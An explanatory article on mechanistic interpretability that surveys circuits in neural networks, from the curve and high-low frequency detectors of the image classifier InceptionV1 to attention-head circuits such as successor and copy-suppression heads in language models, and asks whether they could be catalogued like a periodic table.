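# A Periodic Table of Learned Circuits: Cataloguing Small Circuits in Neural Networks and Combining Them into Larger Ones

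## What is a circuit, and what would a periodic table of circuits have to do?

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples. Engineers choose its design, and a training procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside it until it does well at a task, such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text. Nobody writes down the steps the network follows to reach an answer. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the trained network as a web of connections too dense for a person to read easily. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to understand these connections. One of its main findings is that small groups of connected parts sometimes carry out a computation that a person can describe, such as spotting a curve in an image or continuing a repeated phrase. Researchers call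 such a group a circuit.

Some circuits seem to recur, both within one network and in networks that different people trained separately. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI suggested that if this held widely enough, the recurring circuits could be catalogued, much as chemists catalogue the elements in the periodic table. Large networks have too many connections for researchers to study each new network from scratch, and a catalogue would let them apply what they learned from one network to the next.

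### A part that works more than once

A neuron is a small unit of arithmetic. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number (the weight of that connection), adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before. A common choice for the simple function is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Hertrich (2020), in *Computing the Maximum Function with ReLU Neural Networks*, writes it as relu(x) = max{0, x}, which shows that a ReLU neuron already takes a maximum, though only against zero. One subtraction and one addition extend this to any two numbers:

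max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

The formula b + ReLU(a − b) gives the larger of a and b. If a is larger, a − b is positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and the sum is b + (a − b) = a. If b is larger, a − b is negative, so ReLU turns it into zero and the sum is b. With a = 7 and b = 4, the formula gives 4 + 3 = 7. Feeding that 7 and a new number, 9, into a second copy of the circuit gives 9 + ReLU(7 − 9) = 9 + 0 = 9. Two copies therefore find the largest of three numbers, and n − 1 copies find the largest of n.

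The next layer needs b as well as the comparison. In a plain layered network, every number passed to the next layer goes through a neuron, and ReLU would turn a negative b into zero. The usual fix is to add two neurons, because ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b) equals b whatever its sign. So the part has three neurons, one for the comparison and two to carry b.

*Mathematical Circuits in Neural Networks*, a project write-up on the forum LessWrong, works through several functions of this kind. It derives the best small networks by hand for tasks such as the absolute value and the minimum of two numbers, then checks the results in code. The network for the minimum consists entirely of pieces that also serve simpler functions: one passes a number through unchanged, one flips its sign, one subtracts, and a "greaterness" detector responds when one input exceeds the other. These networks have only a handful of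 neurons, so the exercise shows little beyond the fact that reuse is possible. The write-up proposes looking next for training methods that produce such tidy solutions more reliably, which suggests that ordinary training sometimes missed them.

The maximum has a claim to being a basic circuit. ReLU networks compute functions whose graphs consist of flat pieces that join without gaps, and *Neural network expressivity and simplex subdivisions* (Bakaev, 2025) cites a theorem that every such function of n variables is a weighted sum of maxima, each over n + 1 linear expressions. Zvigelsky and Hart (2025) give a systematic procedure for converting essentially any circuit of gates into a ReLU network. A person could therefore build a network for almost any computation by hand from standard parts, but these results don't show whether training builds networks that way.

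Even this small circuit is hard to catalogue, because networks can compute the same function in different ways. The formula a + ReLU(b − a) also gives the maximum of a and b, as does half their sum plus half their absolute difference. Doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the result unchanged. Two networks can compute a maximum with no weights in common, so an entry for "maximum" has to specify whether it refers to the function or the wiring.

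### The parts of a language model

Most circuits researchers now study come from language models, which use a design called the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each token position then has a running sum called the residual stream. At any layer, the stream equals the starting vector plus everything the components up to that point have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

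Two kinds of component add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. At each token, it assigns a weight to every token up to that point and copies in a mixture of information from those tokens according to the weights. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer contains neurons like those described above and works on each position separately. At the end, the network converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and the token with the highest logit has the highest predicted probability of coming next. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still a standard test model in this research, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, for a total of 144 heads.

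The residual stream also solves the problem with the maximum, because b can stay in the running sum while a single neuron adds ReLU(a − b) to it. More generally, a component in a late layer can read what any earlier component wrote, so a circuit can connect parts many layers apart.

### Features, circuits and motifs

Much of the vocabulary for describing the inside of a network comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay that draws most of its examples from the image classifier InceptionV1. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve in a patch of an image, or the fact that a token ends the phrase "Eiffel Tower". Sometimes one neuron tracks one feature, but in general a feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons in a layer. The further the layer's activity extends along that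 direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

Many neurons respond to several different things, which makes them poor basic units for describing circuits. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic and point out that they make weights hard to interpret. When a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them covers 25 possible relations. Their explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. The slight interference does little harm as long as features that share neurons, such as cars and dogs, rarely occur together. Superposition is still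 a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

A circuit is a subgraph of the network, meaning a set of parts and the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. Researchers differ on what counts as a part. Olah and colleagues use features, while Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small using whole attention heads, a coarser unit, as they acknowledge. Both definitions are still in use, so two researchers who report "the same circuit" may mean the same heads or the same features.

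A circuit motif is an abstract wiring pattern that recurs in many circuits. Olah and colleagues took the term from systems biology. One of their examples is "unioning over cases", where the network detects two versions of a thing separately and then combines them. Universality is the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) distinguishes it from motifs, which repeat within a network.

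The weak version of universality holds that networks learn the same algorithm but may encode it differently, and the strong version adds that their internal representations converge on a shared form. Barez and colleagues judge that recurring attention patterns, features and circuits support the weak version. The evidence for the strong version comes mostly from measures of how similar two networks' activations are, and recent work has found these results fragile.

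### Finding a circuit

Wang and colleagues studied sentences that name two people and then have one give something to the other. If Mary and John visit a shop and the text stops just as John is giving a drink to someone, the network should predict "Mary". They measured success by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 such sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

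The simplest way to learn which parts produce that lead is ablation, which means switching a component off and seeing what happens. Replacing a head's output with zero is an arbitrary way to switch it off, because later components may depend on the usual level of the signal, and Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. The average keeps whatever is constant across those sentences, such as the grammar, and loses what varies, such as which name appears.

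Activation patching is a more targeted test. A researcher runs the network on the original sentence and on a second sentence with different names, then reruns the original with one head's output replaced by its output from the second run, letting everything after it recompute. If Mary's lead collapses, that head carried information that mattered. Path patching makes the swap along a single route from one component to another, which shows which heads feed which. Wang and colleagues used it to work backwards from the heads that act directly on the logits to the heads that influence those, and ended with 26 of the 144 heads.

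Programs can now do much of this. ACDC works backward from the output and deletes every connection that, when patched, changes the result by less than a set threshold. It needs a separate pass for each connection, whereas edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the importance of all connections at once, with two forward passes through the network and one backward pass. Other methods treat a circuit as a mask, a list of ones and zeros that says which components are in and which are out. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) trains such a mask to match the full network's output while keeping the number of ones small. Barez and colleagues observe that learned masks usually give sparser circuits but add randomness, since the result can depend on settings such as the learning rate. In all of these methods, the size of the circuit depends on a threshold or penalty.

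### Judging a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria, and later researchers have mostly kept the names while changing the formulas.

Faithfulness is the degree to which the circuit, by itself, behaves like the whole network. With everything outside the 26 heads knocked out, the right name's average lead fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. A newer version, which appears in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), also subtracts the score that remains when researchers ablate everything:

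faithfulness(C) = (score of C − score with all ablated) / (score of full network − score with all ablated)

A perfect circuit gets 1.

A circuit can be highly faithful and still omit parts of the network that produce the behaviour. Suppose a network contains two identical circuits, C1 and C2, and gives the right answer if either one works. C1 alone is perfectly faithful, but removing it from the network does not stop the behaviour, because C2 still runs. The completeness criterion detects such omissions. Wang and colleagues require that removing any subset of the circuit's parts from both the circuit and the full network should leave the two with similar scores.

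A circuit of 26 heads has some 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads produced small gaps. A greedy search for the worst case found subsets with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the entire effect, so the circuit failed the hardest version of their test. They also tried a cruder circuit, without the heads that act only as backups and those that push against the right answer. Its score was within 0.1 of the full network's, compared with a gap of 0.46 for the careful circuit, even though the cruder one was plainly less complete. The newer formula for completeness is much less demanding. It requires only that the score drop to zero when the circuit is ablated and the rest of the network keeps running. In Wang and colleagues' terms, that tests a single subset, the one that contains the entire circuit.

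Minimality means that the circuit contains no unnecessary parts. Removing one part at a time and looking for a drop in performance can miss parts that matter. In the network with two parallel circuits, every part of C1 would look useless because C2 compensates for any damage to C1. Wang and colleagues therefore let the tester remove other parts first; with C2 gone, each part of C1 matters. All their heads passed, some by as little as 1% of the original lead. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four versions of minimality, from weakest to strictest: the circuit contains some part whose removal breaks it; removing any single part breaks it; removing any group of parts breaks it; and no smaller circuit anywhere in the network does the same job. C1 and C2 are the same size and can both meet even the strictest version, so we can't use minimality to decide which of them is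 "the" circuit.

Real circuits seldom do well on all three counts. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) illustrates the trade-off between faithfulness and sparsity. A circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the network's margin in favour of the right answer. Enlarging it to 189 heads made it outperform the intact model, so it still didn't reproduce the model's behaviour exactly, and it was no longer sparse.

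Faithfulness scores are themselves open to question. Replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts that remain, so those parts compute under conditions that never arise when the intact model runs. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits to see whether the one with the better faithfulness score also gave the intact model's answer more often on new prompts. Among circuits that four automated methods had found for four language-model tasks, the worse circuit had the better score in 13.2–24.4% of pairs. This error rate also depends on the replacement signal. On a task about comparing years, with circuits made by editing a published one, it was 4.4% when the replacement signals came from other prompts and 53.4% when they were zeros. The test on new prompts also runs each circuit with signals from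 other prompts, so it checks behaviour and does not reveal the true mechanism.

A loose definition of what is outside the circuit has a similar effect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that most studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, even those the discovery method did not select, which can make a circuit look better than it is.

### Where the periodic table comes from

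The comparison with chemistry first appears in *Zoom In*, in a passage on universality. Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality were true in the strongest sense, one could imagine "a kind of 'periodic table of visual ..." for researchers to fill in across models. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a handful of socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. The paper also describes intermediate cases, where some lessons carry over between models and others have to be learned afresh. Its evidence, which it calls anecdotal, was that a couple of simple features recurred in several image networks. The proposed table covered only visual features, but the universality claim also covered circuits. Olah quoted the passage again in 2023 when setting out hopes for language models.

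*A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, on the website of the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, distinguishes a modest hypothesis from a bold one. The modest hypothesis is that similar networks with similar data and tasks tend to converge on the best available solution. The bold hypothesis is that there is some finite, and preferably small, family of important circuits to understand. The glossary calls the bold hypothesis "probably false", but a periodic table needs something close to it to be true.

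Chemists also used the periodic table to predict undiscovered elements. When Mendeleev arranged the known elements in 1869, he left gaps, and he later described the elements that belonged in some of them. Three of these, gallium, scandium and germanium, were discovered within two decades. To deserve the comparison, a periodic table of circuits would have to meet three demands.

The table's entries would have to be stable. Iron is the same element in every laboratory, and a circuit in the table should likewise appear in networks that differ in their random starting weights, size and design. Researchers would also need an agreed way to tell whether two circuits are the same, which they don't yet have. In *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) argue that circuits often remain isolated experimental results because the field has no shared formal way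 to state what they compute or when two findings support the same mechanism. They propose giving each circuit two signatures, one for what its components do and one for its structure. This fits the ambiguity in the maximum, where circuits can match in function or wiring without matching in both. Weaknesses in how circuits are scored add to the problem, because a difference between two circuits may come from the networks themselves or only from the ablation methods used.

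The table would also need rules for joining entries, so that someone who knows two parts can predict whether they will connect and what the combined circuit will do. The two copies of the maximum circuit joined easily because the second took as input exactly the number that the first produced. Inside a transformer, one part writes along some direction in the residual stream and the next has to read along that same direction, while other features in superposition interfere from nearby directions. The rules would have to specify when the connection still works despite this interference.

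Finally, a periodic table of circuits would have to order them in a way that allows predictions. Olah has speculated that circuits could be ordered in a graph of dependencies, in which a network needs simple circuits before it can form complicated ones. Someone who knew which circuits depend on which, how much of the network's capacity each takes up, and how far each reduces the loss (the error that training tries to shrink) might be able to explain both the course of training and the gains that come with size. Researchers would also have to use the ordering to predict a circuit that nobody has yet found, or the conditions under which a known one will form, and then confirm the prediction, because explaining known cases afterwards would not be enough.

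## What did the first catalogue, drawn from an image classifier, contain?

Most of the examples in *Zoom In* come from InceptionV1, a network that assigns photographs to the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The network has around 10,000 neurons, which the introduction to the Circuits project in the online journal Distill describes as a lot but still within reach of a group effort. In 2020 Chris Olah's team at OpenAI started by sorting the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers into families.

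InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image. A "curve detector" is one set of weights that gives a separate reading at each position. To work out what a neuron detects, the team looked at the photographs that activated it most and at a feature visualization, an image that a program adjusts from random noise to make the neuron respond as strongly as possible. They also checked which earlier neurons feed into it and which later ones use it. The team wrote entire articles about some neurons but spent only a few minutes on many others.

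### The families, layer by layer

Most neurons in the first layer are either Gabor filters, which respond to an edge or a few stripes at a particular angle, or colour-contrast detectors, which respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. Every image network the team had looked at had both families in its first layer. InceptionV1's versions were messier than most. The team guessed that the training signal had reached the early layers poorly, because the network predates some techniques that make deep networks easier to train.

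A Gabor filter responds only if the edge is in the right place and the correct side is dark. The complex Gabor detectors in the second layer add up several Gabors at similar angles, including pairs that are negatives of each other, so they respond to an edge whichever side is dark. Neuroscientists have known of similar cells in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes images, since the 1960s.

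In the third layer, about a quarter of the neurons respond more strongly to a single long line than to a patch of stripes. Others detect tiny curves and corners, and one detects a very small circle. The fourth layer has detectors for larger curves, triangles, small circles and eyes, and neurons that respond to the absence of colour. Nearly all the large weights into these last neurons are negative and come from colour detectors, so they compute roughly NOT (this colour OR that colour OR ...). The fourth layer also contains high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth or blurry texture on the other. By the fifth layer, the network has detectors for boundaries between objects, spirals and parted fur, as well as crude detectors for small heads.

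The team compared this sorting to the story, which some historians doubt, that Mendeleev wrote each element on a card and rearranged the cards until a pattern appeared. They argued that sorting can be useful before there is a theory to justify it, as when biologists classified species before they had a theory of evolution. They suspected that some of their own families were real, but described many as "categories of convenience" or said they had little confidence in them, and a good number of fifth-layer neurons fitted no simple description. Mendeleev also had atomic weights, which let him order the elements without relying only on their similarities. For the 2020 families, the only comparable basis for ordering was the layer in which each one appeared.

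### How a curve detector is put together

The best-studied family is a set of ten curve detectors in the fifth layer, each tuned to a different angle. For *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly one of these neurons had responded to them. The images that activated it most were nearly all curves at the expected angle. Over its whole range, however, clear and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of its total activity. The researchers attributed the rest to noise and labelling errors, and a closer look did reveal faint curves that Cammarata had missed in many images.

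Drawings were a cleaner test because the researchers could vary one property at a time. Simple drawn curves raised the neurons' activity as much as 24 standard deviations above average, and changing the colour or brightness made little difference. As the team rotated a picture, one detector gradually stopped responding and the next one started. The drawings also revealed a weakness, since barely visible changes in angle or curvature could shift a neuron's response by several standard deviations.

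The weights show how the network builds these detectors. A fifth-layer curve neuron reads a 5-by-5 grid of positions in the fourth layer, with one weight for every fourth-layer neuron at each position. In a neuron that detects arches, the weights from the fourth-layer neuron that detects smaller arches are positive along an arch-shaped path through the grid and slightly negative or near zero elsewhere. So a small curve that follows the path at any point adds to the neuron's total input. The weights from the neuron that detects the opposite curve, a cup, are negative along the path, so a cup there lowers the total and can silence the arch detector. Detectors for curves at other angles have the same pattern of weights, rotated to match.

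Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, call this motif equivariance, meaning that rotating the picture has the same effect as switching from one neuron in the family to another. They also found it for other changes, including size, hue and, in the middle layers, mirror images. Some families are missing rotated copies. Equivariance makes a circuit much easier to study, because someone who understands one member of a family largely understands the others. In the curve circuit, this leaves about one-fiftieth as much to understand.

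### Boundaries, dogs and cars

The team took the high-low frequency detectors as evidence that their method could find features they hadn't thought of. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) reports 15 of them in the fourth layer. Typical photographs that excite them show something sharp and detailed, such as the mesh of a microphone, in front of a blurred background. Nearly all their strongest inputs from the third layer fall into two groups, one that responds to fine texture and one that responds to coarse texture, regardless of angle. On one side, each detector has positive weights from the fine group and negative weights from the coarse group, and on the other side the signs are reversed. All 15 detectors combine these two groups, but in different spatial arrangements.

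The fifth layer uses these detectors mainly to find the edges of objects. Of the 20 fifth-layer neurons most strongly connected to the family, eight detect boundaries of some kind. They combine the change in texture with ordinary edges and changes of colour, and mostly ignore which side has the finer detail. Olah and colleagues point out that the same pattern of weights can also appear with inputs and outputs swapped. For example, the network combines colour-contrast detectors at many angles into a detector for a spot of one colour surrounded by another, which responds the same way at every angle.

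In layers deeper than the five catalogued, the circuits involve whole objects. ImageNet includes around a hundred breeds of dog, and many neurons in InceptionV1 respond to them. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit over four layers that has separate pathways for dogs facing left and dogs facing right. At each step the neurons in one pathway inhibit their counterparts in the other, which sharpens the contrast between them. A final set of neurons takes positive input from both pathways and responds to a dog's head facing either way. This motif is called unioning over cases, and the complex Gabors are an early, simpler example. The researchers were surprised that training had found this solution rather than a cruder one, such as responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. To test the pathways, they removed the right-facing detector for a head with a neck, and the network then misclassified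 animals that faced right.

The third motif, superposition, appeared in how the network represents cars. One neuron in a middle layer detects cars by combining windows at the top of its field of view with wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such neuron, and the network instead spreads the car signal across several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Since the network already had a clean car detector one layer earlier, the mixing can't simply be a failure to separate cars from dogs. This makes it a useful example for a catalogue of motifs, but a neuron-by-neuron list would miss the car feature in the later layer.

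### Rebuilding the curve circuit by hand

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their understanding of InceptionV1's curve detectors by building their own. They wrote a small program that set about 50,000 weights, for hundreds of neurons across five layers, based on their description of the algorithm and without copying InceptionV1's values. Gabor filters feed early line detectors, which feed detectors for longer lines and small curves, which feed the final curve detectors. The handmade neurons responded to drawn curves much as the learned ones did, across a range of radii and angles.

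This is stronger evidence than any picture of what a neuron responds to, because a network built from a mistaken account of the circuit would probably have failed. But it covers only the core of the circuit. Unlike the handmade version, the learned detectors also work when colour and texture vary, and many of the small weights into them remain unexplained.

### Do the same families appear in other image networks?

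*Zoom In* gave anecdotal evidence that two families of features, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, recur across networks. Olah and colleagues found both in three other image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also found them in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, and in plain networks that they trained from scratch on ImageNet. They warned that two neurons can respond to the same pictures without detecting the same thing. For example, a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would often agree. They said a proper test would show the same features in many networks, and then the same weights connecting them.

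Schubert and colleagues partly did that for one family. They found high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. In AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3, they broke the incoming weights into two components, and each time one responded to fine texture and the other to coarse. The method was set to produce two components, so the number means little, but it doesn't force one to be fine and the other coarse. InceptionV1 has a narrow layer at this point that might have encouraged this split, but the split also appeared in networks without one.

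Olah and colleagues also tried a network whose design forced half its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies. Its accuracy was dreadful, by their own account, but it learned counterparts of InceptionV1's curve, boundary, divot and fur families. They counted this as a successful prediction. The design guaranteed the rotated sets, so the informative part is that the network learned features similar to InceptionV1's.

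Cammarata and colleagues planned a third article on curves, which would compare models, but the project's index on Distill lists only the first two. The 2020–21 evidence is therefore limited to a few low-level features that people identified by eye in convolutional networks trained on photographs.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) also reports curve detectors in the second layer of an image transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and treats each one as a token, without built-in convolution. Each detector responds to a specific angle, and together they cover the full range. This supports universality for curve detectors, though it doesn't show that the transformer builds them from smaller curves as InceptionV1 does. The same network has features that respond to particular rows, columns or patches of the image. A convolutional network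 treats every position alike and is unlikely to form such features early on, so some entries in a periodic table of circuits would probably depend on the design of the network.

### Missing entries

The 2020 catalogue listed neurons, so it could miss features in superposition. To find such features, researchers now often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Ideally, each direction corresponds to one feature.

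*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied this method to the same five layers. The original ten curve detectors left two wide gaps in the angles they covered, which Cammarata and colleagues had attributed partly to "double curve" neurons that respond at two angles. Gorton found curve features that fill several of the gaps. One double-curve neuron split mainly into two ordinary curve features and a leftover double-curve feature. When Gorton increased the penalty that keeps the sums short, the leftover shrank and the two ordinary curves grew, which suggests that the neuron was two curve detectors in superposition. A second-layer neuron that the 2020 team had been unable to classify split into brightness gradients, colour contrasts and complex Gabors. Gorton presents these as examples, not as a systematic survey.

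So the families proved more reliable than the list of their members. The number of curve detectors in InceptionV1 depends on the tool and its settings, and there may be no right number. Gorton has since pointed to evidence that the curve features form a manifold, a continuous shape. If so, any list of separate detectors is only a sample of that shape, and a table would need one entry for curves, with the angle as a variable.

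Gorton (2024) tested the families themselves in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns each feature together with a layer's responses to 32 versions of the picture (16 rotations, each with and without a mirror flip). Two features count as similar if some rotation or flip makes them match. Plotted by this measure, the features of the fifth layer formed clusters that largely matched the families the 2020 team had sorted by hand, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder gave much blurrier groups. The method also found, without being programmed to, that a curve matches itself only after a full turn, whereas a line does so after half a turn. This is the best evidence that the families aren't just categories of convenience, but it covers only one layer of one network, and the method assumes that rotated copies belong together.

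### High-low frequency detectors in mice

*Zoom In* proposed a harder test of universality, in which researchers would use artificial networks to predict a feature unknown in biology and biologists would then look for it. Olah and colleagues thought that finding it would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026, first posted in 2023), Ding, Tran and colleagues showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice while recording thousands of neurons in the first area of the cortex that processes vision. They trained a network to predict each neuron's response to any picture. For each neuron, they then generated 20 pictures that should all excite it strongly but were as different from one another as possible, and showed them to the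 same mice. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, these pictures produced about 75% of the response to the neuron's single best picture, compared with a predicted 85%.

For many neurons, the 20 pictures shared a structure. One part of the neuron's field of view had to contain a fixed pattern, while the other could contain any crop of a certain texture. In about 77% of neurons, the texture side had the finer detail. The researchers also ran the model on photographs of birds with the bird and the background replaced by stripes. Almost all the model's neurons (99.1%) responded most strongly to a crop that contained a boundary, most often one where only the width of the stripes changed. The resemblance to InceptionV1 is more impressive because Ding and colleagues had not built frequency contrast into their method.

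The mouse neurons resemble InceptionV1's detectors less closely than the parallel suggests. InceptionV1 has 15 specialized detectors, whereas in the mice the preference is a tendency across most of the neurons sampled. The two sides of an InceptionV1 detector have nearly symmetric weights, but the mouse neurons tolerate shifts on only one side. The experiment with stripes was run on the model, not the animals. Ding and colleagues also became more cautious. In the abstract of a 2025 version, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, they suggested that "universal visual representations" govern both brains and artificial networks. The published abstract omits this, and in the discussion they say only that the property may be common to both.

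They also studied wiring with a map of the synapses in one mouse's visual cortex. Neurons tended to tolerate more variation than the neurons that fed them, as complex Gabors do in InceptionV1. That comparison rests on 19 input neurons and 706 connected pairs. The neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel proposed this kind of arrangement for the brain in 1962, so it isn't a prediction from artificial networks.

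## Which small circuits have been identified in language models?

Many separate papers describe small circuits in language models, and most of them cover a single type of attention head, which is itself a very small circuit. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, count such work as circuit research, because explaining a component explains part of any circuit that contains it.

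Researchers can study two parts of an attention head separately. The QK (query-key) circuit sets the attention weights. It turns the vector at the current token into a query and the vector at each token so far into a key, and the tokens whose keys best match the query get the most weight. The OV (output-value) circuit is a matrix that turns the vector at an attended token into what the head adds to the residual stream. This matrix doesn't change with the text, so a researcher can apply it to the vector for any word and see which logits rise or fall.

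Most searches started from a skill. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, looked for heads that move one step along a sequence such as the days of the week. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that pick up a task from examples in the prompt. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) examines how models copy a fact out of a long document, and Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, studied how a model picks items out of a list. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, instead started from one head in GPT-2 small and asked what it does across all kinds of text.

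These are the main parts that researchers have named so far:

| Part | Reads | Writes | Test | Found in | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | The token just before the current one | That token's identity | Share of attention on the preceding position | 11 heads in GPT-2 small, among other models | Simple, clear attention pattern |
| Duplicate-token head | An earlier copy of the current token | A signal that the token is a repeat | Selectivity: attention to the earlier copy, divided by attention to a random earlier token | GPT-2 small, medium and large; Pythia-160M | Behaviour only; one of four candidates failed a control |
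| Induction head | The token that followed an earlier copy of the current token | A higher logit for that token | Induction score: attention to that token | Many models, from toy networks to Claude Haiku 3.5 | Strong: weights and ablation agree |
| Successor head | A token with a place in a sequence | A higher logit for the next item | Successor score: share of test tokens for which the next item comes out on top | GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2, from 31 million to 12 billion parameters | Strong for the step; the mechanism is partly known |
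| Copy-suppression head | A token that is in the text and that earlier layers already predict | A lower logit for that token | Both halves of the head, read from the weights | GPT-2 small and medium; weaker in Pythia | Very strong for one head, thin elsewhere |
| Function-vector head | The answers in worked examples | Part of a vector that triggers the task | Average indirect effect: gain in the right answer's probability after patching | GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Llama 2 | Strong for the group's effect; how each head computes its share is unclear |
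| Retrieval head | The passage that the model is copying | The next token of that passage | Retrieval score: how much of the hidden passage the head tracks | Llama 2, Qwen and models derived from them | Behaviour and masking |
| Filter head | List items with the requested property | A higher logit for the matching item | Causality: how often patching the heads' queries changes the model's choice as predicted | Llama-70B, Gemma-27B | Strong for selecting by meaning; fails on other filters |
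| Year comparison (late MLP layers) | A start year | Higher logits for later years | Circuit tracing on one sentence form | GPT-2 small | Good for that task |
| Last-digit neurons (first MLP layer) | A number token | Its last digit | Ablating single neurons | Pythia-1.4B | Good; two other methods give similar results |

### From "Thursday" to "Friday"

Gould and colleagues found successor heads from the weights alone. The word "Thursday" enters the model as a vector, the first MLP layer processes that vector, and the writing half of one head turns the result into a change in the logits. If "Friday" gains more than any other day, the head has passed for "Thursday". The researchers repeated this for numbers up to 200, number words, "first" to "tenth", days, months, their abbreviations, and letters:

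successor score = (tokens whose next item gets the highest logit in its own sequence) / (all tokens tested)

"Sunday" counts as correct if it leads to "Monday". A head with a score above one half counts as a successor head.

One fixed matrix can step through days, months and numbers. This is possible if the first MLP layer splits each token's meaning into a position and a sequence. "Thursday" then becomes "fourth" plus "day of the week", and the head only has to turn "fourth" into "fifth". Gould and colleagues tested the split in the largest successor head of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. They trained one projection to extract the position and another to extract the sequence, then recombined parts of different tokens. Combining the position part of the Roman numeral IV with the sequence part of "Monday" gave "Thursday", although the training had included no Roman numerals. The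 method failed only on the numerals I, V and X, probably because they are also ordinary letters.

The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to find features for the last digit of a token's position in an ordered sequence, such as the numbers or the months. The feature for 2 is active in "2", "32", "February", "second" and "twelve". When the researchers subtracted the 5 feature from "fifth" and added the 7 feature, the head's highest-scoring ordinal word was "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months.

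The last-digit features did not work for days or letters. The split into position and sequence still applies to "Thursday", but the last-digit features don't explain the step to the next day. They also don't explain the head's strong bias towards later items. Given "fifth", for example, it favours "ninth" over "second". The head must therefore use some other information about numbers as well.

### How copy suppression works

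Researchers label heads by layer and position, counting from zero, so L10H7 is head 7 in layer 10. McDougall and colleagues studied this head in GPT-2 small. One of their examples is the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should end in "war".

At "and", components in earlier layers predict "love" because it has just occurred and language models tend to copy. The residual stream therefore points partly along the direction for "love". L10H7 turns this into a query, which best matches the key at the earlier word "love". The head's writing half then adds a vector that lowers the logit of "love".

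Suppose the logits are 12 for "love" and 11 for "war". Between these two words, "love" has a probability of 73%. If the head subtracts 2 from the logit for "love", leaving it at 10, the probability of "war" rises to 73%, even though its logit is still 11.

The weights support both steps. When McDougall and colleagues gave the head a query for a predicted token, the strongest match was that same token for 95.7% of the vocabulary. When the head attended to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 84.7% of cases. They then deleted everything else the head does. At each position they kept only its attention to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of the output that lowered those tokens' own logits. They measured how far the model's predictions moved from the originals, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference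 between two sets of probabilities:

share explained = 1 − (shift with only copy suppression kept) / (shift with the whole head ablated)

On ordinary web text this came to 76.9%. Few other entries in the catalogue have a figure like it.

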